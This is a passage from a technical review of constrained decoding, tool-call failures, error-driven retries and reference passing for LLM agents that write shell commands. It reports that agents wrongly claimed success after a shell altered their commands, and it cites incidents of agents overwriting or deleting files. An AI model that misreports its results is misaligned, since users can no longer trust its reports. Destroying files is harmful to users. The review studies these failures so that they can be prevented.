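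| Output | Probability without a grammar | Share of all valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a b` | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 8% | 60% |
| `c d` | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 92% | 40% |

Without a grammar, the model writes something valid 39% of the time, and 92% of those valid outputs are `c d`. With masking, both `a` and `c` are legal first tokens, so the software picks `a` 60% of the time. The only legal token after `a` is `b`, so its probability rises from 5% to 100%. Greedy choice would produce `a b` every time. Masking discards the original 5%, which was a sign that `a` was a poor way to start a valid output. In a shell command, `a` might be a utility that the model would normally follow with a flag outside the grammar.

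Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named this problem and worked out what the software should do instead. To keep the model's own proportions among valid outputs, it should choose each token with probability

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \cdot c(y_{\le t})$$

Here $p$ is the model's ordinary probability for a token, and $c$ is the chance that the output would be valid if the model continued without constraints after that token. In the example, $c$ is 0.05 after `a` and 0.9 after `c`, which gives the correct shares of 8% and 92%. Masking in effect sets $c$ to 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely.

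Masking does little harm if a model nearly always finishes with a valid output, because $c$ in the formula is then close to 1 after every likely token and the proportions hardly change. Distortion should therefore be a smaller problem for strong models that rarely make syntax errors.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it got right about 90% of the time. When they added a grammar that accepts only `00000` and five-symbol strings starting with 1, the success rate fell to 30%. About half the time the model started with 0, after which the grammar allowed only `00000`. Many of the strings starting with 1 must have failed too, presumably because the model would normally have continued until it reached a 1, but the grammar ended the string at the fifth symbol.

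### Restoring the model's own proportions

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely, throw away invalid outputs and try again. The valid outputs then keep the same relative frequencies they have when the model writes without constraints. In the example, this would take between two and three attempts on average, but with a strict grammar and a long output it could take millions.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, instead adjusts its probabilities after each attempt. The first attempt uses ordinary masking. Suppose it produces `a b`. The software has now recorded that 95% of the probability after `a` went to blocked tokens, so it lowers its estimate of $c$ after `a` from 1 to 0.05. On the next attempt, the chance of choosing `a` is 0.03 out of 0.43, or 7%. Once an attempt has also produced `c d`, the software has the exact proportions.

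Real grammars take far longer, because the software has to discover each dead end before it can allow for it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slows down badly when there are many. Other sampling methods converge on the same proportions. One, from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), repeatedly rewrites part of a finished output. *TreeCoder* (Princis, 2025) reports that this rewriting method can converge quickly on structured tasks, while a method that develops many outputs in parallel needs more memory.

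Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do the learning in advance. They let a model write 1,000 outputs without a grammar, then train a tiny second model to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether the finished output will be valid. That prediction is an estimate of $c$, and the software uses it to adjust the scores of the legal tokens. In tests on logic formulas and database queries, this brought the output four to five times closer to the right proportions than masking did, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking, and its output was on average further from the right proportions, presumably because it had too few attempts to converge.

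All of these methods are meant to preserve the relative probabilities that the model assigns to valid outputs. That helps only if the model assigns higher probabilities to better outputs, which small models often fail to do.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose most likely next words are "great" and "huge", both of which the grammar forbids. The model picks "real", the most likely word still allowed, and ends up with "real disaster", even though the grammar also allowed "major success", which was correct. Tuccio and colleagues train the model under the grammar to change which words it favors.

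In training, the model writes four candidate outputs for each input, all within the grammar. A frozen copy of the original model gives each candidate two scores: how probable the output is given the input, and how probable the input is given the output. The second score penalizes vague outputs that would suit almost any input. Training makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely and doesn't require correct answers.

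The researchers tested this on three sizes of Llama. The tasks were turning English into gloss (a written notation for sign language), sorting scientific abstracts by field, and finding names in text. Beam search, one of the comparisons, keeps several partial outputs going at once and returns the most probable. Scores are out of 100:

| Task | Model size | Masking, greedy choice | Masking, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy choice |
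|---|---|---|---|---|
| gloss | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| gloss | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| gloss | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| abstracts | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| names | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain over greedy masking is 9.8 points. On names, though, beam search with the untrained model did better at every size. Part of the gain may come from training on the task rather than from undoing distortion. A new grammar requires new training, so the method is a poor fit for an agent whose tools change with every request.

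For the 1B model, the researchers also tried a method that draws ten outputs and reweights them to correct the bias that masking introduces. It scored higher than greedy masking on names (51.1 vs. 43.4) and abstracts (44.2 vs. 38.6) but lower on gloss (30.2 vs. 33.9), so correcting the bias evidently does not guarantee a better answer.

### Grammars that forbid right answers

A grammar may also leave out valid outputs, including the best answer, which the model then can't write. NVIDIA's models failed some Bash tasks only when they were constrained, and NVIDIA blamed incomplete grammars for some of these failures.

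Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured the damage on programs in TypeScript. They used a checker from earlier research that enforces both syntax and types while the model writes. It covers most of the language but not, for example, imports or calls to a function that the program defines further down. These are the shares of 159 problems that the models solved, averaged over ten runs at a low temperature:

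| Model | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| Code Llama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% |

One problem was to count even and odd palindromes. Without constraints, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it below. With constraints, it wrote `is` but couldn't finish the name because no such function existed yet. It wrote `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number, so the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

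Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, but the checker would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%. Some constrained runs also repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or five minutes. But only 3.5% of Qwen2.5 32B's runs hit a limit, so unfinished programs explain only part of its 10-point loss.

Training can adapt a model to the checker. After Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for programs that the checker accepts, its score with constraints rose to 77.6%, but it scored 82.0% without them.

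For a cleaner test, the researchers switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files with lines such as `days = 8`. TOML is simple enough for a grammar to cover its whole syntax, and they could then remove one feature at a time. In the last column, the grammar forbids the space before the equals sign, so the model has to write `days= 8`, which means the same thing:

| Model | No grammar | Complete grammar | No space before `=` |
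|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The scores measure exact matches on 100 tasks. The complete grammar helped the smallest model a lot but made no difference to the largest, which already made almost no syntax errors.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of functional correctness of up to 97%, is the relative drop from 62.5% to 1.9% for one model under one odd restriction. In 97% of those runs, the model reached the limit of 512 tokens or one minute, so the figure mostly reflects unfinished outputs. One guess is that the model, unable to write a space and an equals sign, kept adding letters to the name instead. Strangely, forbidding all optional spaces did this model less harm (15.7%).

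Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested names did no measurable harm, probably because the models would rarely have used either. So the damage seems to depend less on how much of a language the grammar leaves out than on how likely the model is to use the missing part.

A shell grammar could fail in the same way. If the grammar for `find` doesn't include `-not`, the model can't exclude the `debug` logs and may well archive them too, as it might with a skeleton that has no slot for exclusions.

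### Forcing the utility name

Even a very light constraint can backfire. Since Llama 3.1 8B gave such low probabilities to the first token of correct Bash commands, Westenfelder and colleagues tried forcing each answer to begin with the name of a utility. The model could choose any utility from a list and then continue freely. These are the scores on their 300 tasks:

| Model | Baseline | Forced to start with a utility | Not forced, command extracted |
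|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 19% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 21% | 6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26% | 6% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 8% | 62% |

All three Llama models improved on the baseline, while every Qwen model got worse. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 61% to 8%.

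The baseline's different prompt can't explain the collapse, because the last two columns share a prompt and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 62% in the last one. However, the shared prompt makes the Llama gains less impressive. All three models did better when the researchers extracted the command from an unconstrained answer, so the constraint may have helped mainly by preventing an opening sentence or formatting mark, not by improving the choice of utility.

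Nobody seems to have established why the Qwen models failed. Perhaps they depend on opening a code block before they write a command, and write something else without one. The constraint may also have split utility names into tokens that these models rarely see, or a software bug may have affected only Qwen. Checking the raw outputs would probably identify the cause.

### Whether format rules weaken reasoning

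Researchers disagree most about whether a required format makes a model reason less well. Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues raised the question in 2024 after testing several models with JSON and two other formats. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), they found significantly worse reasoning, with larger losses under stricter rules. Later findings were mixed. Fan cites a study by Ray (2026) in which strict schemas made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points, and one by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

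Part of the disagreement comes from confusing asking for a format with enforcing it. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, enforce it with a grammar, or do both. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions in competition maths, graduate-level science and logic, using four formats. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points compared with a free-form answer, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

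Unreadable answers don't account for the loss, because when the format was broken, the scorer searched the text for the answer. Enforcing the format also raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% without making more answers correct. Formatted answers tended to be shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and correct answers most often became wrong where the format had changed the length most. This suggests that the format disrupted the models' working.

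Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with 200 school maths problems and three open models:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 |

Here, asking for JSON helped two of the models and did little harm, but enforcing it badly hurt the third. Verma says the figure for gpt-oss-20b is noisier than the others.

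Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and got different results, so it is hard to accept either conclusion as a general rule. On competition maths, Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON lowered the model's score by 9.1 points, and that asking for it and enforcing it lowered the score by 15.6 points in total. On Verma's easier problems, asking for JSON raised the score by 4.2 points, and enforcing it then lowered the score by 1.2. The prompts and schemas also differed. The effect evidently depends on the model, the task and the schema, so developers have to measure it for the combination they use.

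The effect of constraints is easy to mismeasure. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% with unconstrained answers because its thinking mode was on and it ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

Fan argues that a format does harm when a task already pushes a model to its limits. On school maths, asking for JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points for any of four models. On the hardest level of a competition maths set, these were the results:

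| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed instructions, answer in prose | Similar instructions, answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The middle column controls for the long prompt that the JSON version needed. The long prompt alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28.

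Haiku's results don't fit this explanation well. Haiku did as well as Sonnet with free reasoning, so it was apparently no closer to its limits on these problems. Yet it lost 36 points, while Sonnet lost almost none. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to answers that reached the token limit, which would also explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for Fan's view, since it still lost 28 points with four times as many tokens and no answers cut short.

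Stronger models seem to lose little. Besides Haiku, Lee and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, and found no overall loss from asking either for a format. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in either study, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on an advanced maths competition when Fan asked for JSON, but the difference is only seven problems out of 133.

Enforcing a format can still make a newer model's output worse. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on maths when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, a format that marks up text with tags. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. This didn't happen with JSON, perhaps because OpenAI trained the model mainly on that format.

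All of these tests use problems that need several steps of reasoning. Many commands need almost none, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls, where a schema also rules out wrong answers. But some commands include a value that the model has to work out, like the `+7` in the running example.

### Reasoning first, constraining last

A tool call can leave a model no room to reason. Fan gave GPT-4o mini the same hard maths problems and required it to submit each answer through a function call. It wrote only the arguments, with no working, and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text. When the call was optional, it used the function for only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning before making the call and also scored 57%, about the same as it did in free text.

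This suggests letting the model reason in ordinary text and applying the grammar only to the final command. The software would switch the grammar on when the command begins, much as XGrammar-2 already can for tool calls.

Fan tested a version of this without a grammar, by asking models to solve the problem in prose and then restate the solution as JSON:

| Model | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning first, then JSON |
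|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Haiku and GPT-4o mini recovered 80% and 87% of what they had lost. (The figures differ slightly from the earlier table because Fan ran the tests separately.)

Lee and colleagues had models answer freely in one request, then put the answer into the required format in a second. Across 72 combinations of model, task and format, the two-request method was significantly better than a single formatted answer in 42 and significantly worse in 2. Turning on the models' thinking mode gave a larger average gain (9.2 points, compared with 6.8) but made 11 combinations significantly worse.

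In both studies, weaker models lost accuracy even though the formats had room for reasoning before the answer, so adding a reasoning field to the schema does not fully solve the problem. A schema with no such room is worse in principle. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A certain kind of circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however large the input.

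The extra text takes time and money to generate, and using two requests roughly doubles the number of tokens. The model also has to transfer its conclusion to the command, which gives it another chance to miscopy a path. Many current models already reason before they answer, so for them the main concern is that the grammar doesn't apply to the reasoning.

### Tool calls that disappear

Sometimes none of a model's tools fits the request. If a grammar accepts only the names of the available tools, the model has to call one anyway. Adding "None" to the list allows the model to call no tool, but small models still choose a tool too often.

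Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each of 200 user requests appeared twice, once with a list of ten tools that included a suitable one and once with a list that didn't. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if nothing fitted, and the grammar allowed "None" as well as the ten tool names. The requests were in English in the first run and Korean in the second.

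Compared with free answers, the grammar lowered the share of correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and made no clear change in the other two. It made the models better at picking a tool for requests that needed one, so a test with only those requests would have shown only a benefit.

A grammar also makes the model stop after a short answer, which has its own effect. Lee therefore added a condition in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the rate of correct refusals by 20.0 points and the grammar raised it by 19.5, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have found almost no effect. Much of the grammar's gain came from making answers readable, since 545 of the 698 refusals it turned from wrong to right had contained no readable answer before.

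With one-line answers in English, the grammar cut the smallest model's correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5% and raised its correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%. At those rates, the grammar improves overall accuracy only if more than 47% of requests need a tool. Even then, it may not be worth using, because an unnecessary call can do more damage than a missing one.

The loss looks like another case of distortion. A model can decline in many ways, such as "None", "Sorry" or "There is no suitable tool", and the grammar blocks all but the first. Some of the probability of the blocked replies then goes to tool names. Lee's measurements are consistent with this. When the total probability on blocked first tokens was below about 48%, it was unrelated to the damage to a given request, but above that level it strongly predicted the damage. The study didn't test larger models, which may put more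 probability on "None" even before the grammar is applied.

A schema can also stop a model from calling tools at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports this failure in a working agent that had both tools and a JSON schema for its final reply. The agent stopped looking things up, even for tasks that required outside information. When the researchers removed the schema and changed nothing else, the agent called its tools again. They reproduced the failure with several open models.

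This happened because the software applied the schema from the first token. The schema required a JSON object, which starts with a brace, but these models start a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, so the software blocked the opening bracket of every tool call. The model could only write a final reply straight away, and because that reply fitted the schema, nothing looked wrong.

Li and colleagues fixed this by splitting the work into two passes. In the first, the model can call tools and no schema applies. In the second, it writes its final reply under the schema, with the results of the calls already in the text. This restored the tool calls and kept the replies valid without retraining. Developers can check for the problem by running the same tasks with and without the schema and comparing the number of tool calls.

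## Checking, retrying and keeping long values out of the model's output

A grammar can't tell whether a directory exists, or whether it's the one the user meant. Ordinary software can test some of this before a command takes effect, and ask the model for another attempt when a test fails. NVIDIA's syntax check and second attempt were a short version of this. A fuller loop looks like this:

1. Parse the command without running it. For Bash, `bash -n` does this.
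2. Check its flags, fields and types against a schema or the utility's documentation.
3. Try the command in a way that changes nothing.
4. If a check fails, show the model its command and the error message, and have it write a new one.
5. Repeat until a command passes or the model runs out of attempts.

For the running example, step 3 could run the `find` half alone, which lists the matching files and leaves them as they are. The checks then catch these errors:

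| Error | Parser | Flags and types | Trial run of `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing quotation mark | caught | not reached | not reached |
| `-mtme` instead of `-mtime` | passes | caught | not reached |
| `/var/log/ap`, which doesn't exist | passes | passes | caught |
| `-cfz` instead of `-czf` | passes | passes | passes |
| `-mtime -7` instead of `-mtime +7` | passes | passes | passes |
| `/var/log/api`, which exists | passes | passes | passes |

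The command with the wrong directory passes every check because it is otherwise valid. But the trial run prints a list of files, and a user who knows the system may notice that they belong to another application.

Models are worse at noticing a wrong value than an explicit error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, interfered with one tool result per task and recorded whether the agent treated it as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value of the right type. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, so stronger ones may do better. Instructing Haiku to check every result made no difference.

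### What error messages fix

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested the loop with a compiler as the checker. A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and rejects it if the syntax is wrong or it calls a function that doesn't exist. Sixteen open models wrote C programs for 699 tasks, first with a single attempt and then with up to five attempts and the compiler's error messages. These are the shares of programs that compiled for five of the models:

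| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% |

Syntax errors fell by 75%, and undefined references (calls to missing functions, or no main function at all) fell by 87%. Both figures cover only the tasks where the compiler helped most, so the average effect was probably smaller. The number of failed programs on these tasks fell from 948 to 334. The study also had no condition with five attempts but no error messages, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

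A program that compiles can still fail to do its task. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 in each condition. The number that failed outright fell from 26 to 14, but the number that were correct rose only from 12 to 16, and the rest did part of the task.

The messages helped less when they didn't identify the mistake. If a model wrote Python instead of C, for example, the compiler reported a string of C syntax errors, and wrong-language mistakes fell by only 44%. *LH-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models. Its agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered from more than 85% of errors that came with compiler-style messages, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous signals about configuration.

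For the newest models, the wording of an error message hardly seems to matter if the mistake is in the call itself. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) made tool calls fail and varied the error text for five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. When the call had a badly formatted value, a missing field, the wrong tool or a nonexistent identifier, the agents recovered 79% to 99% of the time. "Operation failed." worked about as well as a precise explanation, since the model can see its own call.

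The wording of the error message mattered a lot when the call itself wasn't the cause of the failure. After a call hit a rate limit, agents recovered in 6% of trials when the message said "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it also named the call to repeat. When a login had expired, agents recovered in 82% of trials if the message stated the cause, but in 45% if it also advised running a terminal command, which they had no way to do. With that advice added, GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have fixed the problem. An error message should therefore suggest only actions that the agent can take.

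### Tool errors and finished tasks

If agents fix most of their failed calls, the failures may have little effect on the final result. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 108 tasks involving 32 applications, such as grading homework that students had emailed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. Across models, the rate of tool errors did not correlate significantly with the number of tasks completed.

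Error messages could explain this. Suppose a model calls `archive_files` without the `output` field and gets a message that names the missing field. The model adds it and the second call works, so the mistake uses one extra turn. The score depends only on the final state of the applications, so the failed call doesn't affect it. Li and colleagues suggest that the messages may also help by showing a model how a tool works. The model can recover this way only if the software passes errors back to it. The toolkit they used would have ended the run at the first failed call, so they changed it.

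However, when the paper's appendix compares runs of the same model, most models succeeded less often in runs with tool errors, GPT-5 most clearly. This is compatible with the finding from comparing different models. A model that tries more things will make more errors but also discover more, which could hide the harm from errors when you compare models. Hard tasks produce both errors and failures, which could exaggerate that harm when you compare runs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a single error.

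### Errors that the model didn't make

The loop assumes that the error message is about the text the model wrote, but the software that delivers a command to the shell can change it on the way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls that developers' agents, Claude Code and Codex, had made on Windows. Of these, 426 failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The researchers parsed the original commands again without running them and found that the model was at fault in only 84 cases. In 306 cases the delivery software had damaged a valid command, usually by cutting it short. (The remaining 36 failed in a further program that the command had started.)

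The agents treated all 306 as mistakes in their own text. They recovered from 162 by retrying, but gave up on the others or didn't try again. In a separate test, 13 models each wrote a correct command to save a change with a message containing quotation marks, but PowerShell, a Windows shell, received a damaged version. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the agent wrongly reported success.

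On Linux, the same two agents' commands arrived intact. Where commands are altered in delivery, software can parse the original text first, so that it doesn't count a delivery fault as a model error. It can also deliver the command in a file or as a list of arguments, which leaves less for the programs in between to parse incorrectly.

### When a second attempt is unsafe

Retrying with a corrected command doesn't undo what the first attempt did. Suppose `/backup/app-logs.tar.gz` already contains last month's logs, and an agent runs the version with `-mtme`, which replaces the archive with an empty one. The corrected command will save this month's logs, but last month's are lost if the server has already deleted its own copies.

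After a timeout, the command may or may not have taken effect, so retrying it could run it twice. That is harmless when creating a directory with `mkdir -p`, but it could place a duplicate order. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's agent toolkit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. Developers should turn on automatic retries like these only for calls that can safely run more than once.

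*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of them and deletions 39%. According to the study, users and agents can't reliably recover from the damage. In the running example, the code could write the archive under a temporary name, check that it contains the files `find` listed, and only then give it its final name.

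### A million steps without an error

Another option is to ask the model several times and compare the answers before running anything. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The puzzle involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

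GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly weak model, received a separate request for each move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model wrote the next move and the new position. It never saw a long history of its own answers, which rules out self-conditioning.

For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability $p$, all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), and the required lead is $k$ votes, the winner is right with probability

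$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99.9%, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system made every move correctly. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a few moves were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, including one that needed 18 rounds.

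To reduce such repeated errors, the software discarded any answer that was malformed or reached 750 tokens. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,000 of the shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the overall error rate. Discarding suspect answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong, which is when voting is most likely to fail.

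The extra length probably didn't cause most of these errors, though the data can't rule out that it added some. Every move called for the same short answer, so a 700-token response usually meant that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong and it kept reworking the problem. Cutting off such a response wouldn't fix the reasoning, but a new attempt would start without it. A limit for commands would have to depend on the task. A call to `archive_files` needs well under 100 tokens, so 700 would be suspicious, while a long script may need 700.

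Meyerson and colleagues treat bad formatting as another sign of confusion, so they discard malformed answers instead of repairing them. The function-calling results for XGrammar-2 are consistent with this, since calls that were valid only because of the grammar seemed less reliable than calls that would have been valid without it. A grammar that forces every output into the right format also hides this warning sign.

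Voting is harder to apply to whole shell commands, because several different commands may be right and split the vote. It should work better with a skeleton, where software can compare the answers slot by slot. Voting might catch the wrong directory if the model writes `/var/log/api` only occasionally. But if the model has misunderstood the request, it will probably write the same wrong path every time, and that path will win the vote. Voting also requires the model to generate at least three answers instead of one.

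### Passing values by reference

Long values call for something else, because the surest way to prevent copying errors is to spare the model the copying. In passing by reference, software stores a value under a short name, the model writes the name, and ordinary code inserts the value before the command runs. Suppose a user wants to check the archive against a 64-character hash. The code stores the hash as `expected_hash`, and the model writes:

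```
{"archive": "/backup/app-logs.tar.gz", "sha256": "$expected_hash"}
```

In the running example, `find` similarly sends the file names to `tar` through the pipe, so the model never has to write them.

In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) built this into an agent running Llama 4 Maverick. One tool described a molecule as a grid of 2,097,152 numbers, and a second tool needed the whole grid as input. Passing the grid through the model would have taken about 20 million tokens, far more than fit in its context window. With references, the agent finished the task using 1,234 tokens on average. On a smaller task that the agent could also finish without references, they cut the average from 6,411 tokens to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11. The study doesn't report whether the answers became more accurate.

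Their names were also long, since each contained a random 36-character identifier that the model had to copy. A miscopied name fails visibly because nothing is stored under it, whereas a miscopied path might match one that exists. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a similar design and proposes restricting the model to names that are in use, which a grammar could enforce.

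*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) provides some evidence on accuracy. It tested GPT-4.1 on questions about graphs (networks of connected points) of increasing size. The model was generally less accurate when the prompt contained a copy of the graph than when it could look up parts of the graph by reference. Above 1,000 points, the copy no longer fitted in the prompt, and every answer using that method failed. Below 100 points, copying was usually cheaper and faster. The test measures reading and changing data more than reproducing it, so it provides little evidence of how many miscopied arguments references prevent.

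*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project summary that gradually drifted as successive agent sessions inherited it and wrote it out again. Moving the summary to a file with a fingerprint, which let each session check that it had the right version, stopped the drift. But the paper found no strong studies of keeping tool output in files, only two accounts from practitioners.

References can lower accuracy when the model has to read a value and not just pass it on. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, had agents run a chemistry simulator and answer questions about its report. Saving the report to a file instead of showing it directly lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. GPT-5.2 lost 9.4 points in a test that held the simulation fixed, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude 4.6 models showed no clear loss. The GPT models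 often didn't open the report and used another output file that gave more digits. They then truncated a value such as 2.75065 to 2.750, when the right answer was 2.751. GPT-5.2 returned to its original accuracy when it was told to answer from the report.

The model also still has to choose the right reference, and it can write `api_dir` where the command needed `app_dir`.
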